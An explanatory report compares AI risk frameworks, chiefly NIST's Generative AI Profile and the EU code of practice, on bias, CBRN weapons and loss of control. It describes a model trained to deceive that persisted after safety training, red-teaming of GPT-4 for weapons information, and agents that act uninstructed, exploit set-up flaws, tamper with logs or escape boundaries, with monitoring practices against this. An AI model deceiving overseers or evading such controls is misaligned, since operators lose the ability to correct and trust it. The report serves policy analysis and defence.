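# AI risk frameworks that put bias, weapons and loss of control in one document

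## What is a combined AI risk framework, and which documents are examples?

An AI risk-management framework sets out how an organisation should find, judge and limit the harm its AI systems might do. Governments, standards bodies and expert groups have published several since 2023. A combined framework covers both present harm and catastrophic risk in one document. Present harm is harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false output. Catastrophic risk is the chance of sudden and very large harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with an AI model's help.

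The two main examples come from the United States and the European Union. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide to the risks of AI that produces text, images and other content. The EU's code of practice followed in July 2025. Companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks, can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

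Neither NIST's profile nor the EU code gives every risk the same weight. NIST's profile does not list loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The EU code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, which do not include discrimination.

### Risk, and the steps of managing it

Risk managers use "risk" to mean a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, defines risk this way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most capable models, similarly says that a company must estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm.

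Under this definition, a common small harm and a rare huge one can be the same size. In an invented example, a fault that costs a million people ten euros each and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs ten billion euros both come to ten million euros when likelihood is multiplied by cost. However, NIST does not tell anyone to multiply, and the EU drafters let a company express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages against a range of euros.

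Severity also depends on what counts as harm, which requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline is obvious for a poisoning but less so for a difference between groups because, as NIST acknowledges in a footnote, people disagree about when a disparity becomes a harm. NIST therefore highlights cases in which someone ends up worse off than if no AI system had existed.

What an organisation does with the definition is go round a loop. The EU drafters spell the loop out in detail, and they require a full round at least before a model goes on the market:

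1. To identify risks, the developer compiles a list of large-scale harms its model could cause, using past incidents, what it knows of similar models and information from regulators. For each risk it keeps, it writes scenarios of how the harm would come about.
2. To analyse them, it gathers outside evidence (published research, incident databases, interviews with experts or with affected people) and tests the model. The tests can include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the bad behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Then it estimates probability and severity.
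3. To decide, it holds the estimates against its acceptance criteria, the rules by which it judges whether a risk is low enough to proceed. For the four mandatory risks these must include measurable tiers, defined by what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer also leaves a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
4. To mitigate a risk that it does not find acceptable, it can clean the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who gets access, or keep the model off the market. After that it goes back to the beginning and assesses again.
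5. To monitor, it collects user reports, incident data and the findings of outside researchers after release, and any of these can set off a new round.

The Generative AI Profile builds on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, which divides the same loop into four functions. Map, Measure and Manage correspond roughly to identifying risks, analysing them, and then deciding and acting on them. The fourth, Govern, applies at every stage.

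In both schemes, the organisation sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. NIST expects users to bring their own "risk tolerance" to the framework. The EU code is stricter because companies that sign it must write down their criteria, justify them, and give the text to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models.

### Three risks that share a document

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups or how well it performs for them. Where the law forbids the difference, it is discrimination. NIST gives the example of text-to-image models in 2024, which under-represented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. Bias can be harder to see when a language model works worse in some dialects or in languages other than English, but people trust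 it equally in all of them. Anyone can check for this kind of harm by counting outputs.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. The worry is that a model could give someone without scientific training the knowledge to make such a weapon. NIST wrote in 2024 that, in the research it had seen, language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, records that by 2025 several companies were releasing new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is not evidence that anyone has built a weapon this way.

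Loss of control is the hardest of the three risks to illustrate, since in its full form nobody could switch the model off. US agencies already plan for the early stages, when operators can still shut a model down. In the autumn of 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance is for cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards that their operators set. The recommended steps include shutting down the behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. The agencies issued this guidance as a separate document, outside the profile.

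### Why the two concerns compete

People who work on present harms, often called AI ethics, and people who work on catastrophic risk, often called AI safety, compete for regulators' time, testing teams inside companies and space in official documents. They also disagree about timing.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that deepfakes, scams and biased outputs were already doing harm, and listed AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control among the worst outcomes that might follow. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that some experts thought such outcomes were decades away, while others thought AI could severely endanger public safety within a few years. Someone in the first group would see time spent on runaway AI as time taken from people whom biased software hurts today, while someone in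 the second would see spending that time on bias as a failure to prepare.

Which risks a framework covers depends partly on the evidence its drafters include. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, issued a declaration that emphasised risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems, but also recognised fairness, privacy and human rights. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the edge of what AI can do, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. They say they aim to complement broader assessments, such as that of the UN's scientific panel, so the narrower scope does not imply that bias matters less.

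NIST, by contrast, had limited its profile to risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced, future systems. That rule made the profile more likely to include bias, which people could already observe, than loss of control, which in 2024 was mostly a forecast.

### The main documents

The AI RMF came first, in January 2023. That October, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 agreed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023). TC260, a Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see a growing concern over loss of control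 in version 2.0. They also point to new material on CBRN misuse and on jobs, and to a rubric for grading risks.

| Document | Who issued it | Date | How it arranges risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST (US) | January 2023 | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with safety and fairness among them |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | October 2023 | One unranked series that includes both CBRN and discrimination |
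| Generative AI Profile | NIST (US) | July 2024 | Twelve unranked risks, without loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 (China) | September 2024; version 2.0 in September 2025 | Version 2.0 has a rubric for grading risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts with a mandate from governments | January 2025; second edition in February 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions and society-wide effects; bias only in the 2025 edition |
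| EU code of practice, safety chapter | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | July 2025 | Four mandatory risks, and others that the company identifies |

The International AI Safety Report synthesises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so a company cannot follow it the way it can follow the others. It is in the table because it covers the same dissimilar risks together, and because drafters of other documents borrow from it. NIST, for example, based its suggested grouping of its own twelve risks into malfunction, misuse and effects on society partly on the interim edition.

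### Three ways to arrange the list

These documents follow three basic designs, and some of them mix two.

A flat list gives every risk the same standing. NIST's profile is one example. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, so CBRN comes first and harmful bias sixth. The G7 governments' Hiroshima Process code is another. It puts weapons, cyber attacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias and discrimination in one series, and companies commit to give them attention "as appropriate". Users of a flat list can still rank the risks. NIST notes that organisations may wish to allocate resources by severity and likelihood, and the G7 governments call for measures in proportion to the risks, but in both cases the company judges what is severe, likely or proportionate.

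In a list with a mandatory core, the drafters pick a few risks that no user may skip. In the EU code's safety chapter these are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Every signatory must take all four through the whole risk-management loop, even if it doubts that its model poses the danger.

An open set names only broad types of risk, and the company works out which particular risks apply. The EU Code of Practice adds an open set to its core, with five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Non-discrimination is one example in a long series that signatories draw on when they compile their own lists. The company then decides which entries are systemic risks, which in the AI Act means large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. So a developer could consider discrimination, conclude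 that it is not a systemic risk for its model, and take it no further under this chapter, although other EU law would still bind it. The AI RMF is close to a pure open set, since each organisation looks for its own risks with the seven characteristics as a guide.

These differences raise the questions of who ranks the risks and whether a shared list balances attention between bias and catastrophe or whether each entry reduces the effort spent on the others. A company with a limited testing budget will put some risks ahead of others however the document is written. The drafters can set those priorities, limit the company's choice, or leave the decision to the company.

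## How does NIST's Generative AI Profile handle twelve risks at once?

A NIST "profile" is a version of its AI RMF adapted to one setting or technology. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the agency to write one for generative AI, which it published in July 2024. About ten pages describe twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than thirty pages of tables suggest what to do about them. The profile is voluntary, but according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making applications built on language models accountable, the AI RMF has gained practical force through procurement guidance, sector regulators and state laws.

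### The twelve risks

In the order in which NIST prints them, the risks are:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or design tools for such weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, stereotyping, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks or misuse of people's health, location or other sensitive data.
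5. Environmental impacts: the energy and carbon costs of training and running models.
6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, or growing emotionally attached to it.
8. Information integrity: false or misleading content, whether by accident or in organised campaigns.
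9. Information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: above all sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent.
12. Value chain and component integration: data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

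Some of the twelve risks are about what a person might do with a model, others are about what a model gets wrong, and the last is about where a system's parts come from. They also overlap. For example, a sexual deepfake of a real person is abusive content and can violate privacy too.

### How the weapons and bias entries differ

NIST begins its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk with "In the future" and writes that generative AI "may" make weapons, or the knowledge behind them, easier to get. It describes bias mostly in the present tense, writing that models under-represent some groups in pictures of professionals and that image generators struggle to avoid stereotypes even when a user explicitly asks for something else.

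NIST based its finding that text models give minimal help with weapons on research from 2023 and 2024, including a RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Biological design tools, specialised systems trained on scientific data, might still help people design harmful agents in ways that a text model cannot. The effect of any AI tool also depends on what currently stops attackers. If they already have the information but lack the laboratory skill, a model that supplies more information changes little.

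On bias, NIST could cite harms already observed, and it drew on journalism as well as academic papers. It also describes a less familiar problem, homogenisation, in which many companies build on the same few models and one skewed model can pass its errors to every company that uses it. NIST calls such models possible "single points of failure". If many employers or lenders use the same model, the same person may be turned down everywhere.

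NIST ends each risk's description by naming which of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI the risk threatens. For CBRN these are "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", and for bias they are "fair with harmful bias managed" and "valid and reliable". NIST links all twelve risks to "safe" except bias and intellectual property, so it treats bias as a matter of fairness and accuracy, not safety.

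Both descriptions depend on a comparison. For weapons, NIST compares a person who has a language model with one who has a search engine. The right comparison for bias is less clear, and NIST settles, in its footnote on baselines, on cases where someone ends up worse off than without any AI. If a medical chatbot answers well in English and poorly in Welsh, Welsh speakers do worse than English speakers but may still be better off than with no chatbot. A Welsh speaker who trusts a wrong answer and does not call a doctor is worse off, and only that case is clearly a harm. This test is strict, and it is not obvious that the pictures of chief executives meet it.

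### What has changed on biological misuse

The finding of minimal help is out of date for leading models. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report records that by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help, so NIST's conclusion about "state-of-the-art" models applies only to the models of 2023 and 2024.

Other parts of the description have held up better. NIST wrote that making a chemical or biological agent would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, and the companies' inability to rule out a danger does not contradict this. NIST also asked which barriers hold attackers back, which is still the right question to ask about newer models.

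### What the evidence rule leaves out

The likeliest reason that loss of control is not among the twelve is the rule by which NIST considered only risks with existing evidence.

The rule is hard to apply because the CBRN description is also largely about the future. One difference is that researchers had run tests on weapons planning by 2024, although the results were reassuring. If that difference is what matters, a risk needs relevant evidence but not a record of actual harm, and early experiments on models that deceive people might also have qualified. The April 2024 draft came closer to covering loss of control than the final text did. In the draft, NIST included misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" in its definition of human-AI configuration, but it dropped both from the final version.

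Some measures that would help with loss of control appear under other headings. NIST suggests that organisations make sure they can deactivate a system and set criteria for doing so, and it includes "autonomous agents" in a list of security threats to assess. A company that did all this would have a way to switch its model off, but none of the twelve risks would lead it to ask whether the model might resist.

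The list can also leave out present harms. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) quotes Jessica Newman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, who regretted that NIST had ignored requests for a risk category on jobs and the workplace. NIST noted that fewer studies had looked at how generative AI affects work than at how AI in general does, which may be why it left the category out.

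### An optional way to group the twelve

The April draft asked the public whether NIST should sort the risks into categories. In the final version NIST kept the alphabetical list and put one possible grouping in a footnote:

- Malfunction: confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, value chain, and harmful bias and homogenisation.
- Misuse by people: CBRN, data privacy, human-AI configuration, obscene content, information integrity and information security.
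- Effects on society, which NIST also calls systemic risks: data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property.

The grouping treats weapons as misuse by people and bias as a fault in the model. Data privacy appears in all three categories. Some placements are debatable. Human-AI configuration falls under misuse, though it covers people who trust a chatbot too much, and bias that spreads from one model to a whole industry looks like an effect on society. NIST acknowledges that some of the risks belong to more than one category.

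### From a risk to an action

Each table in the second part of the profile starts from an outcome in the AI RMF, such as having a plan for incidents, and lists actions that would help an organisation reach it. Every action has a code, a description and one or more tags that name the risks it addresses. The code MS-2.11-002, for example, marks the second action under outcome 2.11 of the Measure function. NIST lists the types of work involved, such as testing or oversight, under each table.

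That action is about bias. The outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results, and NIST gives the action two tags, one for harmful bias and one for dangerous, violent or hateful content. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort job applications. Following the action, it would:

- run field tests with people from different groups, to estimate how likely each is to meet biased output;
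- have testers try counterfactual prompts, which change one detail such as the applicant's name, and prompts with little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", to see whom the model has in mind;
- apply standard fairness metrics to the sorting results;
- work out further measures with experts and the communities affected;
- after launch, have people read a sample of real output and mark anything that denigrates a group.

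A model can satisfy one standard fairness metric and fail another. Demographic parity requires the model to pick the same share of applicants from each group, while equal opportunity requires it to pick the same share of each group's qualified applicants. Say 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 25 in group B are qualified. The model picks 40 of the qualified people in A, 20 of those in B, and nobody else. It has picked 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But it has picked 40% of group A and only 20% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. NIST names both metrics without saying which matters more or how large a gap is acceptable. If the company decides it has a problem, it has to look under Manage, where action MG-2.2-004 suggests remedies such as re-sampling the data or re-ranking the output. MG-4.2-001 then calls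 for publishing reports on performance and improvements.

The CBRN example, GV-1.3-003, comes under Govern, in an outcome about matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. Its tags are CBRN and information security. NIST suggests that before an organisation develops highly capable models, it should write a test plan and a response policy, so that it can check periodically for dangerous CBRN or cyber capabilities. The action does not specify any tests. Related actions fill in some of the gaps:

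- Before and during development, the developer brings in national security professionals where the risks call for it, and reviews the training data for CBRN information, which it removes where appropriate.
- During testing, it checks how the system handles requests about making weapons, and whether people can get round the safeguards.
- For the release decision, it sets minimum thresholds and has a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable.
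- After release, it monitors the system for CBRN risks.

The developer sets every threshold itself. This action has less than the bias action on how to measure the danger, but the actions around it have more on when to stop. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published more detailed advice on misuse the same day in a separate draft. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the draft set out seven approaches to preventing harms such as models helping people develop biological weapons.

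### How many actions each risk gets

The profile's tables contain 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. This fits the "just over 200" in NIST's announcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, a law firm's summary of the final text, gives over 400. That figure may come from the April draft, for which Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* also gave more than 400.

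The table below shows how many separately coded actions NIST tagged with each risk. An action with several tags counts once under each. The count combines tags that differ only slightly in wording and leaves out "Civil Rights violations", a tag NIST used once that is not one of the twelve risks.

| Risk | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 15 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 73 |
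| Human-AI configuration | 14 | 10 | 23 | 11 | 58 |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | 12 | 9 | 24 | 12 | 57 |
| Information security | 16 | 6 | 19 | 10 | 51 |
| Value chain and component integration | 22 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | 13 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 8 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 31 |
| Data privacy | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 29 |
| Intellectual property | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
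| Confabulation | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Environmental impacts | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The profile has nearly twice as many actions for bias as for CBRN. Thirteen actions are tagged only for bias, fourteen for both, and none only for CBRN. So the profile still gives advice on bias even though it also covers weapons.

The totals are a poor guide to which risk NIST thought more important, though. Information integrity comes first largely because the public working group that advised NIST dealt with only four topics, one of which was content provenance (ways to trace where a text or image came from). Nearly half of the actions tagged with information integrity mention provenance by name. The actions also differ in size. The fairness assessment above involves several studies, while others involve a single document. The count also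 leaves out the general advice that accompanies the AI RMF, which NIST expects organisations to use as well.

The tags fit the actions only loosely. Of the thirteen actions tagged only for bias, one is about keeping redundant copies of data and model weights, and a few others are more about homogenisation than discrimination. An action on documenting any risk that an organisation cannot measure is tagged only for information integrity.

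The kinds of action NIST suggests differ by risk. The actions it tagged for CBRN include setting minimum thresholds for approving a release, planning how to halt a project, and protecting whistleblowers. None of these is tagged for bias. The largest group of bias actions, 24 of 57, is under Measure. A company that followed the tags closely would study bias at length, and would more often connect weapons than bias with the decision to stop.

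### Who decides what comes first

NIST leaves organisations to rank the risks themselves. It says only that they "may" allocate resources by severity and likelihood, and it suggests in action GV-1.3-005 that each keep its own hierarchy of risks. One outcome under Measure has organisations start with the most significant risks, and one under Manage has them respond to those they consider high priority, but neither specifies which risks those are.

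The profile's closest thing to a criterion for ranking risks is GV-1.3-006, where NIST gives examples of unacceptable risk. These include cases where severe harm is already happening and cases where large-scale harm could happen, but there is no guidance on which an organisation facing both should deal with first. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a non-NIST document that also builds on the AI RMF, goes further by including a section on high-priority steps.

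NIST leaves the ranking of the risks open, so readers can supply their own. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that seven of the risks were among the most significant NIST had identified. The seven included CBRN, environmental impacts and intellectual property, but not harmful bias.

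## Who shaped the NIST list, and what has happened to it since?

NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days. NIST's editorial board approved the final text on 25 July 2024, and NIST published it the next day, on the deadline.

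NIST had released a draft in April, one of four it put out as the White House executive order passed its 180-day mark, according to National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024). The April release left three months for public comment and a rewrite.

### A working group with four topics

To get outside advice, NIST set up a Generative AI Public Working Group, which worked together in an online workspace. NIST limited the group to four topics:

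- governance, meaning an organisation's policies and who answers for them;
- content provenance;
- testing before release;
- disclosure of incidents.

NIST included weapons and discrimination as risks to which the four topics apply, not as topics in their own right, since a developer can test for either before release and report either afterwards. NIST acknowledges that its suggested actions "primarily address" the four topics and says it may cover more of the AI RMF in later versions.

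It is less clear who chose the twelve risks. In the April draft, NIST credited the working group with identifying them and called the process "consensus-driven", but it removed both statements in July without explaining why. The group probably supplied the list, but the final wording is NIST's.

### What changed between April and July 2024

NIST had asked commenters whether it should combine or condense any actions, and the final version is much shorter. The Govern tables went from 122 actions to 58 and the Map tables from 79 to 39. The weapons and bias entries changed in different ways.

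| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the weapons entry | CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| What it covers | Easier access to information on CBRN weapons or dangerous biological materials | Also design capabilities, and dangerous materials or agents of any kind |
| Name of the bias entry | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |
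| What it covers | Hateful or stereotyping content, worse performance for some groups, uniform data and output | Amplified social biases, gaps in performance that result in discrimination, uniform output |
| Actions under Govern and Map | 201 | 97 |
| Of these, tagged for CBRN | 5 | 17 |
| Of these, tagged for bias | 27 | 21 |

The new word "capabilities" in the weapons entry matters because biological design tools could help someone design a harmful agent without revealing any existing secret. A definition limited to information would cover that case poorly.

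NIST also changed the evidence it cited. In April it described how testers had got GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to give general information on unconventional weapons, including vulnerable targets and companies that could build a weapon. It left this out in July. In April it had also reported research indicating that current language models could not plan a biological attack. In July it claimed only that the models gave minimal help beyond a search engine "at the time these studies were conducted", and that finding soon went out of date.

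The rise from 5 to 17 CBRN actions overstates the change. Seven of the 17 are new to these tables, including plans to test for dangerous capabilities and to halt a project, the use of national security professionals, and the protection of whistleblowers. Another seven, such as the minimum thresholds for approving a release, were already in the draft without a risk tag, and NIST only added the CBRN tag. Even so, the new actions are substantial, because several affect whether a project goes ahead.

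In April, NIST suggested policies to keep harmful material, "particularly CBRN information", out of training data. The final Govern tables omit that action. Under Map, NIST now makes a weaker suggestion, that organisations consider the disclosure of "inappropriate" CBRN information when they set their data policies.

NIST moved hate speech and stereotyping content out of the bias entry and into the one on dangerous and violent material, so the bias entry became more clearly about unequal treatment. It added the word "discrimination" to the definition, along with the footnote on when a disparity counts as a harm. It also expanded the example of image generators, which in April had mentioned only women, to cover racial minorities and people with disabilities.

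The number of actions tagged for bias fell from 27 to 21, a smaller cut than in the tables as a whole. Three of the actions that NIST dropped had suggested that organisations evaluate the demographic make-up of their AI teams, work to make the teams more diverse, and verify that they had done so. NIST kept one action on building teams that reflect a range of demographic groups and another on choosing representative test participants. It made the cuts under Biden, a year before the White House told it to remove references to diversity. They look like part of the general shortening, though NIST did not give a reason.

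Some of the other cuts affected how organisations rank the risks. In the draft, NIST marked 17 of the 23 outcomes under Govern and Map as "foundational", meaning that the actions beneath them were the minimum an organisation should take. It also suggested measuring risk as likelihood multiplied by magnitude. NIST left both out of the final version. The draft therefore came closer to a method for setting priorities, although a minimum that included most of the document would not have narrowed the choices much.

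The April draft also lacked the rule that limits the profile to risks with existing evidence. It described an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive answers and found that it kept doing so after they applied standard safety techniques. In July, NIST added the rule and removed the experiment. The experiment had not shown that a model would start deceiving people by itself.

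### Who asked for what

NIST took comments until 2 June 2024. On the last day, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), a biosecurity research group, sent a letter about the CBRN entry. NIST then widened that entry but did not say whether the letter was the reason.

NIST did acknowledge public comments on one point of terminology, noting in a footnote that some people objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words treat software as if it were human. NIST had already made much the same point in its draft, so the comments changed little.

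The two versions of the profile show no open clash between the civil-rights and national-security agendas. NIST sharpened the bias definition and widened the weapons definition in the same revision, so neither entry was cut back to make room for the other. But this is weak evidence of agreement. NIST did not record who asked for which change, and a dispute within the working group, or between the letters from civil-rights groups and those from industry, might not appear in the text. Only the letters could show what each side wanted and how much of it NIST adopted.

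### A separate guide to misuse

NIST published the profile on 26 July 2024 as one of four documents issued under Biden's order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Three were final, and the fourth, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was a draft open to comment. The draft came from the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to continue the work that the order began.

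AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models, for example to develop a biological weapon. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many purposes. "Dual-use" means it could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. AI 800-1 does not cover errors, so a model that ranks job applicants unfairly would be outside its scope.

A change NIST made to the profile fits this division. In the April draft, NIST said "generative AI" would generally mean generative dual-use foundation models. In July it removed "dual-use", so the profile applied to a wider range of models, while the narrower group had its own guide.

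NIST's guidance therefore covered weapons in two places but bias only in the profile, since none of the other three documents in the package dealt with bias separately. (The profile does refer readers to NIST's earlier work on bias.) The split in the weapons guidance probably also helps explain why the profile suggests a test plan for weapons capabilities but specifies no tests. A developer would have to look for those in AI 800-1 or ask its own specialists.

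However, NIST kept weapons in the profile despite the split, and added CBRN actions while the institute was preparing its separate guide. The two subjects also still shared some tools. On the same day, NIST released Dioptra, a platform for measuring how certain attacks degrade a model's performance. NIST suggests using Dioptra in one action, which it tagged with seven risks, including CBRN and bias.

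### The White House changes course

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that produced the profile, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, claiming, as The National reports, that it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas". The revocation did not cancel the profile, which had never been binding. That month, NIST still described the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) web page as developed partly to fulfil the 2023 order. By June 2026, it had removed that description.

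A more direct instruction followed in July 2025, when the White House published a 28-page AI Action Plan. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, traces it to an order Trump signed in January, after which agencies took comments from academia, civil society and industry. NIST says in a notice now attached to its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) that the plan tasked it with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

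The White House directed this at the AI RMF, not the profile, but the two are hard to separate because the profile's actions serve AI RMF outcomes. One outcome under Map is that the people who work on AI reflect demographic diversity, and another under Measure is that the organisation has assessed the environmental impact of its models. If NIST deletes or rewrites these outcomes, the profile will contain actions for outcomes that no longer exist. Misinformation matters even more to the profile because it falls under information integrity, the risk with the most actions.

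None of the three subjects is a weapons or security risk. Bias is not named among them, but the effect on it depends on how broadly NIST reads "diversity, equity and inclusion". If NIST reads the phrase narrowly, it would edit the outcome on team diversity and keep the one that calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias. If it reads the phrase broadly, it might remove or reword both. In that case, an organisation could still test whether its hiring tool rejects women more often than men, but it could no longer cite NIST's framework to justify the budget.

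The White House's AI Action Plan also calls on NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards and methods for AI failures, according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025).

### What business asked NIST to keep

In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department about the coming revision of the framework. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that they expected "targeted modifications" and asked officials to preserve its "core structure and functions". They argued that the framework gives everyone a common language, works across jurisdictions, and has already cost companies a good deal to implement.

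In the passages the journal quotes, the associations defend the framework's structure and its voluntary, flexible character. They do not ask NIST to keep its references to any particular harm. A revision that kept Govern, Map, Measure and Manage but removed the three subjects would seem to meet their request.

### The consortium drops "safety"

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies, universities and other organisations can contribute to NIST's work on measurement through its companion body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, saying the change reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption.

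The programme changed less than its new name might suggest. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups. One works on the bias and other limits of generative tools, and another on chemical and biological security. The rest deal with testing, the science of measurement, the risks and effects of AI, and documentation.

Ten months after the Action Plan, NIST still had groups for both bias and weapons in the same consortium. This is evidence of what NIST intended to work on, not of results. FedScoop notes that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to know what the members had done under either name.

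### New guidance for agents that act without instruction

In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents with AI agents, which include the risk that NIST had left out of the profile as speculative. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order directs agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's centre has changed its name again to match, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

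The agencies call an agent's significant uninstructed action a "control incident" if it compromises the operator's controls. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. An unauthorised payment that nobody directed the agent to make can be a control incident.

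The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Before a run, the operator assesses the risk, gives the agent as little access as possible, and plans for agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. During the run, the operator monitors the agent's actions and reasoning and makes sure the agent cannot interfere with the logs. The operator also sets traps that reveal whether an agent has escaped its boundaries.

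If an incident occurs, the operator shuts down the agent, pauses similar ones and preserves the evidence. The operator restarts the agent only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The agencies add that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

This goes well beyond the profile's general suggestion that organisations be able to deactivate a system, but it still covers only incidents that an operator can contain. The practices are voluntary. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article and a member of a task force in NIST's consortium, expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, though no court has to adopt that benchmark.

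NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. It plans to update its main guide to computer security incidents, perhaps in two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. The other, which NIST has not committed to, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. If NIST writes it, everyday malfunctions and runaway agents may again share a document, though the plans MeriTalk describes do not mention bias.

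### Where the framework and the profile stand

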